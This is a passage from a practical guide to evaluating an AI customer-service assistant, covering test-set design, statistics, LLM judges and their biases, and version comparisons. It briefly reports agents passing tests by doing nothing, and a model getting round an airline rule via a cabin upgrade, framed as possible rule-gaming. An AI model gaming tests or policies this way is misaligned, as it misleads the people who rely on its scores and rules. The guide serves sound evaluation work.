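One plainly worded message and one vague message for each give the shop 16 cases, and the policy determines the right outcome for all of them. The shop might otherwise wait months for a real customer to complain on day 91. A person still has to read the messages before adding them to the golden set, because a model asked for a vague complaint may write one that doesn't mention a fault.

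Privacy can also determine where test examples come from. Li and colleagues released no customer transcripts and wrote all their tasks around invented records. For sensitive conversations, the advice on hamel.dev is to look first for customers who agree to share theirs, then ask experts who already have access to the data to read it, then try redaction, and use generated data only as a last resort.

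### How many cases, and which kinds

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures. Many teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds of cases, but a small set can show the large effects that early changes to a product tend to have. If a developer repairs the shop's search and the number of passing cases rises from 3 of 30 to 24, the improvement is clear without a statistical test. As the product matures, the effects get smaller and the set has to grow to detect them. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change, and puts more weight on covering the known kinds of failure than on the number of cases.

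A set of 30 gives only a rough idea of how good the assistant is. Rudd and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of cases needed to estimate a pass rate, where m is the expected rate, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

For a pass rate of about 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 246 cases. With 30 cases, the margin is about 14 points. Comparing two versions needs a different calculation, which a later section covers. The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of the requests being measured, so it doesn't apply to a set of past failures.

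The set must also include cases where a behaviour should *not* occur. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it wanted the model to search for things like the weather but to answer "who founded Apple?" without searching. A set with only questions that need a search would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything. The team wrote cases of both kinds and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find a good balance.

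The shop has the same problem with refunds. If every refund case should end in a refund, an assistant that pays everyone scores 100%. The test set therefore also needs cases where the right response is to refuse, such as the unwanted toaster on day 41, to balance the kettle case. The eight combinations above contain four refunds and four refusals, so an assistant that always pays would pass only half. Similarly, hamel.dev suggests including roughly equal numbers of questions that the help pages can and can't answer.

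If a test case calls for a refusal and checks only that the order record hasn't changed, an assistant that does nothing will pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail ones. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a similar error in τ²-bench, where a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred her to a member of staff without making the return. The agent passed because the database hadn't changed and nothing in the test required the return.

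The shop can fix the toaster case by requiring a reply that refuses and gives the correct reason. It can then run a dummy assistant that always answers "Thank you for your message" and review every case the dummy passes. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people might delegate to an agent, reports a check of this kind on 397 tasks, in which the dummy passed none.

### What the overall score means

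Suppose the shop has since fixed its worst search problems and built a set of 200 cases. Order-status questions make up 60% of the shop's conversations, refunds 30% and complaints 10%. Refunds and complaints make up a larger share of the set than they do of real conversations, because they go wrong more often and those failures do more damage.

| Type | Share of conversations | Cases | Passed | Pass rate |
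|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Refunds | 30% | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Complaints | 10% | 60 | 36 | 60% |

The assistant passes 161 of the 200 cases, a raw score of 80.5%. The shop can also weight the score by traffic, as it did with the ratings:

0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 85% + 0.10 × 60% = 88.5%

The raw score is the share of the test set that the assistant passes, and it is useful for following one fixed set from version to version. The weighted score estimates the share of a normal week's conversations that the assistant would handle correctly. A manager who wants to know how customers are faring should get the weighted score. It implies about 1,150 failures among 10,000 conversations: 300 in order status, 450 in refunds and 400 in complaints. Refunds produce the most failures even though complaints have the worst pass rate.

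The two scores can move in opposite directions. If a new version passes 45 of the complaints but only 54 of the order-status cases, the raw score rises to 83.5% and the weighted score falls to 87%. The raw score also changes with the mix of cases in the set. If the shop adds 40 complaint cases and the assistant passes 60% of them as before, the raw score drops to about 77% although the assistant is no worse, while the weighted score stays at 88.5%.

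Including extra complaints makes their pass rate more precise with little loss of precision in the weighted score. A set of 200 cases in proportion to traffic would have only 20 complaints, and the margin of error on their pass rate would be about 21 points. With 60 complaints, it is about 12 points. The margin on the weighted score is about 4 points with either mix.

As with the ratings, the weighted score is only as reliable as the sample within each type. If the 80 refund cases all came from past failures, the 85% score wouldn't apply to refunds in general. The shop should tag each case with its source and calculate the weighted score only from cases drawn at random. It can report scores on past failures, experts' cases and generated cases separately.

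Traffic weights also treat all failures as equally bad, even though a false promise of €400 is worse than a clumsy answer about a parcel. To account for this, a team can report the checks that should block a release separately from those whose failure it can tolerate, which hamel.dev recommends over complicated weighted scores.

### When the labellers disagree

To check whether people apply the shop's written expectations in the same way, two support agents separately label 100 of the assistant's replies to the test cases as pass or fail. The sample should contain plenty of bad replies, since two people can easily agree about 100 good ones. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommends 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more labelled replies. If the product doesn't fail often enough, a smaller, weaker model can supply natural mistakes. Yan finds these more realistic than a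 strong model's deliberate errors, which tend to be too obvious or too subtle.

The two agents' labels come out like this:

| | Second agent: pass | Second agent: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: pass | 70 | 8 |
| First agent: fail | 7 | 15 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 replies. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both pass most of what they see. The first agent passes 78% and the second 77%, so if each handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree this often:

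0.78 × 0.77 + 0.22 × 0.23 ≈ 0.65

Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

The two agents therefore achieved about 57% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Yan counts 0.4 to 0.6 as substantial and anything above 0.7 as excellent, and often sees people score only 0.2 to 0.3. Shopify reports 0.69 for its own labellers. These comparisons are rough because kappa depends on how common failures are. If about half of the 100 replies had been failures and the agents had still disagreed on 15, kappa would have been 0.70. The table is more informative. At least one agent failed 30 of the replies, but both failed only 15 of those, so the agents agree less about what makes a reply bad than "85% agreement" suggests.

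The 15 disputed replies are the most useful to discuss. hamel.dev suggests asking which part of the instructions caused each disagreement and what rule would have made the decision clear. Perhaps four were slips, three arose because an agent hadn't seen the order record, and six were about whether a correct refusal must mention the manufacturer's warranty. The shop can add the warranty rule, then relabel every reply it affects, including those the agents had agreed on. For the last two, the agents may have different ideas of what counts as curt, so the shop's expert can decide and record the reason. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a senior expert doing much the same for expert-labelled sets at the company Forum AI.

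A team can also discard examples on which its experts disagree. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, did this at Amazon when they built a set of 500 conversations to check automatic quality scores. Two experts rated each conversation from 1 to 4 for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic, and a conversation entered the set only if both gave it the same rating on each criterion. When a grader disagrees with a label that two experts reached independently, the grader is probably wrong, so the team doesn't have to debate the label again.

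Dropping disputed conversations removes the borderline ones, which are often the hardest for a grader or an assistant. If two experts agreed on each rating 85% of the time and the three ratings were independent, only 61% of conversations would remain. Scores on those will probably be higher than on ordinary traffic. At the shop, dropping the 15 disputed replies would leave a pass rate of 70 out of 85, or 82%. On all 100 replies, the rate could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, depending on how the disputes are settled. Dropping them would also raise the measured agreement to 100% without making either agent more reliable.

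Unanimous cases suit the regression suite, where a failure may delay a release and the team needs to trust the result. The shop should keep disputed cases in a separate group, with both labels and the reasons for them, and report how many there are. A clearer policy will resolve some of them. Others may reflect a lasting difference of opinion, as with the psychiatrists who disagreed about safety and engagement, and a test that accepts either response represents that disagreement more accurately than one that accepts only one.

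### Cases for tuning and cases to hold back

A developer who sees the kettle case fail could add a line to the system prompt: "If a kettle leaks, look up the page on faulty goods." The case now passes, but a customer whose toaster gives off sparks still gets the same wrong answer. Few developers would add a line this specific, but a milder form of the problem occurs whenever people keep adjusting a product based on its score on the same test cases. The product ends up working better on those cases than it does for customers, which is called overfitting.

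Choosing the prompt that scores best on a test set can inflate its score, even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 100 cases, and each has a true pass rate of 85%. If their scores varied independently, the best would score about 92% by luck alone. In practice, prompts tend to fail the same hard cases, which makes the effect smaller, but the winner's score would still be too high.

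The shop should therefore divide its set into *tuning* cases and *held-back* cases. The staff can read the tuning cases, run them as often as they like and work on the failures. They don't read or run the held-back cases until a version is nearly ready for release. Yan uses 75% of the labelled examples for tuning and 25% for the final test. The split on hamel.dev has three parts: 10–20% as examples to put in the prompt, 40–45% for development and 40–45% for the final test. Both splits are meant for developing LLM judges, but the same reasoning applies to the assistant. Any example in the system prompt has to stay out of the test.

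A 75/25 split of 200 cases holds back 50, and a pass rate of 85% on those 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the assistant scores 92% on the tuning cases and 86% on the held-back ones, the gap could easily be due to chance. A drop from 92% to 70% would be a strong sign of overfitting, unless the held-back cases happen to be harder. The shop can make an uneven split less likely by splitting each type of conversation separately, so that both parts have the same mix of order-status questions, refunds and complaints.

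Nearly identical cases should go in the same set, whether tuning or held-back. If the clear and the vague message about a faulty item on day 31 are split between the two sets, the developers will in effect have practised on the held-back case. Conversations with the same customer should also be kept together, as should those that led to the same bug report. The kettle case belongs in the tuning set because a developer has already used it to diagnose the search.

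When someone reads a failure on a held-back case and changes the product in response, that case becomes a tuning case. The team should move it to the tuning set and replace it with a new case from recent traffic. The team should also record each run of the held-back cases, because they no longer provide an independent check if the team consults them before every small decision.

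## Grading responses and checking the graders

Code, people and language models can all decide whether a response passes a test case, but they make different mistakes.

### Three graders on one refund

Suppose a new version of the shop's assistant finds the right page, refunds the kettle and writes: "I've refunded your €40. We only take items back for 30 days, but I've made an exception for you."

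| Grader | What it checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The order record shows one refund of €40 and no other change | Pass |
| Code | The reply doesn't contain "30 days" | Fail |
| LLM judge | The reply doesn't refuse or limit the refund because of the 30-day rule | Pass |
| Support agent | Anything wrong with how the assistant treated the customer | Fail |

The first code check is correct and will give the same verdict every time. The second only roughly captures "must not apply the 30-day limit", and would also fail a good reply explaining that the 30-day rule doesn't cover faulty goods. The judge can tell that reply from one that applies the limit. The support agent notices a fault that nobody had written into the case. The reply presents the refund as an exception, but the shop refunds faulty goods for 90 days, so the customer now has the wrong idea of what she is entitled to. Once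 the shop adds a requirement to the case that rules this out, the judge can check it too.

The graders also differ in how much time and money they require. A support agent who spends two minutes on each of 200 cases needs nearly seven hours for every new version. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that 1,000 verdicts from current LLM judges cost between $0.31 and $7.28, though the shop's traces may be longer than the answers in that study. People also get tired, and Yan reports that annotators can miss up to half of the defects after looking at hundreds of samples. Anthropic recommends using code where possible and LLM judges where code won't work, with people mainly checking the other graders.

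### What code can check

Rechat makes software for estate agents, including an assistant called Lucy. The records that Lucy retrieves contain internal identifiers called UUIDs, which users should never see. Rechat instructs the model in the system prompt to leave them out, and uses a few lines of code to check that it does. The code, printed in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024), removes any text between double curly braces, then fails the reply if the remaining text contains a UUID, which it recognizes as groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12 characters joined by hyphens, where each character is a digit or a letter from a to f.

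This check works on replies to any request and costs almost nothing to run after every change. It catches only the form of leak its author expected, so it would miss an identifier written without its hyphens. Rechat has hundreds of such checks and adds more as users run into new failures. The shop could write similar checks to confirm that a reply contains no other customer's order number, or that any refund it mentions matches the amount in the order record.

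Code can also check what the assistant has done. One of Rechat's tests prompts Lucy to create a contact, then prompts it for that contact's details, and fails unless the database returns exactly one result. Like the final-state checks in the golden set, this test grades the outcome, not the steps the agent took to reach it.

Anthropic's sample graders for a refund conversation also check some steps. They require the agent to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. The identity check is justified because it protects other customers, but the confirmation requirement is harder to justify. If the shop's refund tool already emails the customer, requiring a separate call would fail an agent that had done everything necessary. The shop can still record such steps for diagnosis without using them to decide whether the agent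 passes.

### Writing the judge's question

An LLM judge needs a prompt that contains the question, the reply and any facts the answer depends on. In the kettle case, those facts are the order record and the page on faulty goods. Without them, the judge has no basis for deciding whether 41 days is too late. The prompt should also define pass and fail, with one or two examples of each from the tuning cases.

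Each judge should check one criterion. Yan has never seen a single "God Evaluator" that checks five to ten criteria work well, and when it disagrees with people, it's hard to tell which criterion caused the disagreement. Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each criterion. The shop would ask one judge whether the reply applies the 30-day limit and another whether it tells the customer about the refund. Code can then combine the verdicts.

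A judge can grade a response as pass or fail, or score it on a scale. Yan prefers pass or fail because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is often too subtle for people to judge consistently, let alone a model. Managers sometimes ask for scores so they can move the threshold later, but in Yan's experience they never do.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) provides weaker evidence for this view than it seems to. Three LLM judges and nine experts decided whether research reports written by AI agents met each of a list of criteria. When the verdicts were "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", agreement between judges and experts was 0.53 to 0.57 on a version of the F1 score that gives each verdict equal weight. With only "met" and "not met", it was 0.72 to 0.76. But the researchers produced the second set of verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied", so the experiment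 doesn't show that judges are more perceptive when they have two options. Merging categories can only remove disagreements, and guessing at random among equally common categories would score about 0.33 with three and 0.50 with two, so much of the gain of about 0.2 may come from the merging itself.

If a team uses a scale, it should keep the same one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Models and people agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. On open-ended tasks, the same model could judge an item differently when only the scale changed, so an 8 out of 10 may not equal a 4 out of 5. The researchers didn't test pass/fail grading.

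One argument for scores is that some failures are worse than others. In Anthropic's example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Several pass-or-fail checks can record that difference too. For qualities with no natural threshold, such as brevity, Yan has a judge compare two replies and allows ties.

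The judge also needs an option for replies it can't grade. Anthropic suggests letting it return "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent a reason for a verdict. A person should then review those cases. If a judge returns 150 passes, 40 fails and 10 unknowns, the pass rate is between 75% and 80%. Dropping the unknowns gives 79%, which assumes that they would pass at the same rate as the rest.

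### What sways a judge

LLM judges can change their verdicts because of things that have nothing to do with quality. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven of them, two from 2024 and five from 2026, on pairs of answers of which one was known to be better. They changed one thing that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and counted how often the verdict changed. Some verdicts change even when a judge receives exactly the same prompt twice, so they subtracted those:

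excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on a plain repeat

Swapping the order of the two answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 percentage points for the judges from 2024, but at most 6 for those from 2026. Position bias, the best-known bias of LLM judges, has therefore nearly disappeared from current models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded padding, while all five newer judges marked it down, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. Emotional tone and invented citations still swayed the newer judges about as much as the older ones.

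Some of those reactions may be reasonable. A model rewrote the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, which may also have made them less clear. A judge may also be right to penalize an implausible citation. All the tests compared two answers, whereas most of the shop's judges will grade one reply at a time.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judge models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete.

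A judge may also favour its own model's output, a bias called self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation. *Judging the Judges* found that judges didn't consistently prefer their own model family. The shop should remove model names from what the judge sees, and if it is choosing between two providers' models, it can check the result with a judge from a third provider.

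Cheaper judges may reintroduce old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The typical LLM judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much as the typical decision model, and six of the eight decision models repeated almost every verdict. But all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, which would be a concern for a shop whose assistant often apologises.

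For comparisons, Yan corrects for position bias by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recording a tie if the verdict changes. For single replies, the shop can run a small version of the experiment by taking 100 replies with known verdicts, adding a sentence of apology to each and grading them again. If 15 verdicts change, compared with 3 when the unchanged replies are graded again, the 12-point excess means the judge's prompt needs work. Even an unbiased judge can miss what matters, as with the judges that often preferred a revision that hadn't fixed the user's complaint.

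### Checking the judge against people

To learn how well a judge model applies a team's standards, the team has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who know the standards. Every few days, Husain sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 examples with the judge's verdicts and reasoning, and the colleague added his own. Husain then adjusted the prompt until the judge and the colleague agreed well enough.

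By then, however, the prompt has been fitted to those examples. The final check has to use held-back replies that played no part in writing the prompt. Suppose the shop's support agents have labelled 150 of these and settled their disagreements:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| People: good (100 replies) | 90 | 10 |
| People: bad (50 replies) | 10 | 40 |

The judge passes 90% of the good replies (its *sensitivity*) and fails 80% of the bad ones (its *specificity*). Some teams swap the two names because they treat a failure as the thing to detect, so teams should define both terms in their reports.

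The judge agrees with people on 130 of the 150 replies, or 87%, but that figure depends on how many bad replies the sample contains. If only 10 of 200 replies were bad, the same judge would pass 171 of the 190 good ones and fail 8 of the 10 bad ones, for an accuracy of 89.5%. A judge that passed every reply would score 95% without catching any bad ones. Husain could rely on the agreement rate because about half of his examples were failures, and he warns against using it when one label is rare.

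When failures are rare, most of the replies a judge flags can be good. In the same example, the judge would fail 27 of the 200 replies, but 19 of those 27 are good. That may be acceptable if a person reviews every flagged reply, but not if each one blocks a release. Yan prioritizes catching bad replies, as long as false alarms stay manageable, and compares the judge with human performance rather than perfection.

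### Correcting the score

The shop now runs this judge on one response to each of its 200 test cases, and it passes 156, or 78%. This isn't the true pass rate, because it includes bad replies that the judge let through and leaves out good ones that it failed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

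true rate = (0.78 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.58 / 0.70 ≈ 83%

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. This judge understates the pass rate when the true rate is above 67% and overstates it below that. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the true rate rose from 50% to 90%, the judge would report a rise from 55% to 83%.

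The 83% is uncertain because the shop has judged only 200 replies and measured the judge's own error rates on only 150. Lee and colleagues combine both sources in one formula. Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected one, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, n is the number of judged replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad labelled replies:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

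With the shop's figures, the variance is about 0.0032. Its square root times 1.96 gives a margin of 11 points either way, so the true pass rate is probably between 72% and 94%. A version adjusted for small samples gives 71% to 94%. Treating the judge as perfect would have given 78% with a margin of 6 points, which overstates the precision.

Judging more replies can't bring the margin below about 7.5 points, because the labelled sample is small. The labelled good replies affect the margin most, since most of the assistant's replies are good. By Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget, the best split of 150 labels would be about 107 good replies and 43 bad ones, close to what the shop has.

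If the shop's agents had instead labelled 150 randomly chosen replies and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 6 points, so human grading would have been better for a single measurement. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same labels directly. At a true pass rate of 83%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies would have to be right about 90% of the time to do so, even with unlimited replies to judge. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. However, the shop can use the judge again tomorrow without another day of labelling.

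Reusing it assumes that its error rates stay the same, but they may change when the assistant does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out a tie. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 means that the verdicts carry no information.

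Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but left an interval of more than 100 points. A different method, called PPI++, did better. It starts from the pass rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled replies + λ × (judge's pass rate on all replies − judge's pass rate on labelled replies)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In the biology example, this method put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 5.

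Fiedler prefers PPI++, while Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction. The choice depends on how a team collects its labels. PPI++ needs labelled replies that resemble the ones being measured. The shop deliberately added bad replies to its labelled set, which would bias PPI++ but not the older correction. PPI++ is the safer choice if the shop can label a fresh random sample from each new version. If it reuses old labels, it should at least have people label a few dozen of the new version's replies to see whether the judge's error rates have changed.

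Following Fiedler's checklist, the shop could report its result like this: "The judge passed 78%. Corrected for its errors, the estimate is 83% (95% interval 72% to 94%). The judge passed 90 of 100 good replies and failed 40 of 50 bad ones, all from the current version." When the judge is poor or its error rates differ between versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

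### From expert interviews to a judge

The shop's refund rules are already written down, but before graders can judge many other qualities, such as whether an answer about politics is fair, someone has to turn experts' judgement into rules. Goldfarb and colleagues describe how Forum AI does this for news.

The company interviews senior practitioners about real AI responses, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small internal group turns the transcripts into written standards, each with a set of categories and a space to explain the choice. Other experts, most of whom had no part in writing the standards, then label responses independently. A senior expert settles individual disputes, and repeated disputes about the same standard lead to a clearer definition. When experts still disagree for good reasons, a larger group votes.

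The company builds the judge only after that, using code for every step that needs no judgement. The standards stay fixed from this point, so when the judge's verdicts differ from the labels, developers can change only the judge. Fixing the standards first is worth copying, since people who have seen a judge's verdicts may be tempted to accept them.

The researchers tested agreement on about 100 to 160 held-back items for each standard. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

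| Standard | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether the state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean, three categories | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the judge matches the experts about as well as the experts match each other. The two columns can't establish that, because alpha, unlike F1, corrects for chance agreement. The F1 scores also give more weight to common categories. When all categories count equally, the score falls to 0.75 for source type and 0.73 for political lean. These scores are still respectable, but they would be easier to interpret if the paper had also reported alpha for the judge.

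The company also compared its judge of source quality, built with Claude Code, with judges that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex designed without expert guidance:

| Agreement with the experts | With expert guidance | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole responses (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
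| Average error in a response's score | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided judge did better on every measure, though its ranking of whole responses correlated only modestly with the experts' ranking. The comparison was very easy to win because the unaided agents received a short task description and some examples but no written standards or labels, and had one chance to revise their work. They couldn't have known, for instance, that Forum AI's experts count every commercial source as bad. The result shows that even a strong model won't guess an organisation's standards. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the interviews, the written standards or the labelled examples, and it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that prompt engineering can't close the gap. A comparison with an agent that had received the written standards would have been more informative.

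All five authors list Forum AI as an affiliation, and the company's business depends on the value of expert-based judges. They argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products. The same concern applies to Forum AI, which validates its own judge on test sets it doesn't publish.

### When the grader is wrong

A judge's average error rates don't show which verdicts are wrong, and a faulty test can give the same wrong verdict every time. Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research, is a well-documented example. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's own team separates the causes:

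| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Original harness and grading | 42% |
| Claude Code as the harness | 78% |
| Grading faults fixed as well | 95% |

About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from the harness, but that effect depended on the model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the original harness.

The remaining 17 points came from nine tasks. To allow for small variations, the team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range predicted from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had zero width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only in rounding. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the agent had chosen a valid interpretation that the team hadn't expected. The team marked eight responses as correct and removed the ninth task because the dataset it needed was no longer online.

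These faults attracted little attention when the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures were the agents' own. As agents improve, broken cases make up a growing share of the remaining failures. An Anthropic researcher reported the faults, and the company had an interest in the higher score, but the benchmark's team checked the findings before accepting them.

Graders can also penalise models for following instructions. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation organisation METR in which agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grader only passed those that exceeded it. Models that stopped at the stated score therefore did worse than models that ignored it.

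Claude Opus 4.5's "failed" flight booking in τ²-bench is harder to judge. A customer wanted to move a basic economy booking by two days, but the airline didn't allow changes to such flights, so the test expected the agent to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model instead proposed upgrading the booking and then moving the flights, because the policy let any customer change cabin and let customers in other cabins change their flights. The customer would pay more but could travel on the new date.

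Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but acknowledges that in other contexts a clever way around a rule could count as gaming it. Suppose the shop allows exchanges at any time and each exchange starts a new 30-day return period. The assistant could exchange the unwanted toaster on day 41 and then refund the replacement. This follows the written policy and pleases the customer, but the shop probably never intended it. The head of support, not the grader or the model, has to decide whether it should pass, then change either the test case or the policy.

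In all these cases, the score alone couldn't show what was wrong, so someone had to read what the agent had done. Anthropic says it doesn't take scores at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the transcripts. That person should ask whether each failure seems fair, meaning that it's clear what the agent got wrong and why.

The person checking the judge's grades should read passes as well as failures. If the shop's judge makes its usual errors on the 200 cases, about 17 of its 44 failures will be good replies and about 7 of its 156 passes will be bad ones. A team that reviews only the failures will overturn those 17 and report a pass rate of 86.5% when the true rate is 83%. The CORE-Bench team checked the unsolved tasks by hand and relied on automated grading for the rest, so its corrections could only raise the score. The shop can avoid this by reading all 44 failures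 and a random 40 passes, which takes about three hours at two minutes each. If 2 of the 40 passes are wrong, the shop should expect about 8 wrong among all 156 and read the rest before relying on the total.

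## Telling whether a new version is better

Suppose a developer at the shop rewrites the part of the system prompt about returns. The staff run both versions on the same 200 test cases. The old version passes 170 (85%) and the new one passes 176 (88%). The new version may be better, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Two sources of noise

Some of the luck lies in which cases are in the set. A different 200, collected in the same way, would include a few more hard ones or a few less. The rest comes from the run, because the assistant can pass a case on one attempt and fail it on the next. Much current practice follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the cases as a sample from a much larger population and adds the two kinds of variation together:

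variance of the pass rate = (variance between cases + average variance between runs of one case) / n

When each case runs once, the two terms in brackets add up to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5 points, so the old version's true pass rate is probably between 80% and 90%.

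This formula relies on a normal approximation that works badly for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true pass rates. With 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If an assistant passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, which the shop used for its failure counts, gives 84% to 100%. For 170 out of 200 it gives 79% to 89%, close to the formula's result. The choice of interval matters more for a regression suite, where scores should be close to 100%.

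### Comparing the versions case by case

Both versions ran on the same cases, so the staff can check which verdicts changed:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 160 | 10 |
| Old version fails | 16 | 14 |

The 174 cases with the same verdict can't show which version is better. The evidence is in the other 26, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) divides into "fixes" and "breaks". If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test works out how often 26 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 10 in either direction:

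p = 2 × P(16 or more heads in 26 tosses) ≈ 0.33

Two equally good versions would produce a split like this about a third of the time, so the shop hasn't shown that the new version is better. A much smaller set can be enough when nearly all the changes go one way. In the paper's example, the new version fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

The shop can also put a margin on the difference itself. With 13% of verdicts changed and a gain of 3 points, the standard error is:

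√((0.13 − 0.03²) / 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The true change is therefore probably between −2 and +8 points. If the two scores came from different sets of cases, the margin would be nearly 7 points instead of 5. Testing both versions on the same cases narrows the margin because both tend to pass the easy cases and fail the hard ones, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. This holds for the shop's figures too. A manager who knows only that the old version scored 85% on 200 cases can therefore guess that a gain of less than 5 points won't be conclusive.

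The number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of harm. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on 25,282 questions, with identical settings and a temperature of zero, and 1.3% of the verdicts changed. They then tested versions compressed to reduce running costs. One changed 8.7% of the verdicts with no measurable loss of accuracy, because it fixed about as many answers as it broke. Another changed 9.0% but broke more answers than it fixed, and lost 0.79 points of accuracy (p ≈ 0.00002).

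The ten new failures still need reading. Suppose eight of them are refund cases, and only two refund cases newly pass. By chance alone, at least eight of these ten refund changes would be failures about 5% of the time. The true figure is higher because the shop picked the worst of three types of conversation. Kübler and colleagues describe a simulation that corrects for this, but the developer will probably learn more from reading the eight traces, which takes a quarter of an hour. If the assistant now refunds unwanted goods after day 30, the developer has made it too generous and should fix that, whatever the total score.

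### How many cases it takes

Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, with one run per case, it comes down to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference on one case / (gain to detect)²

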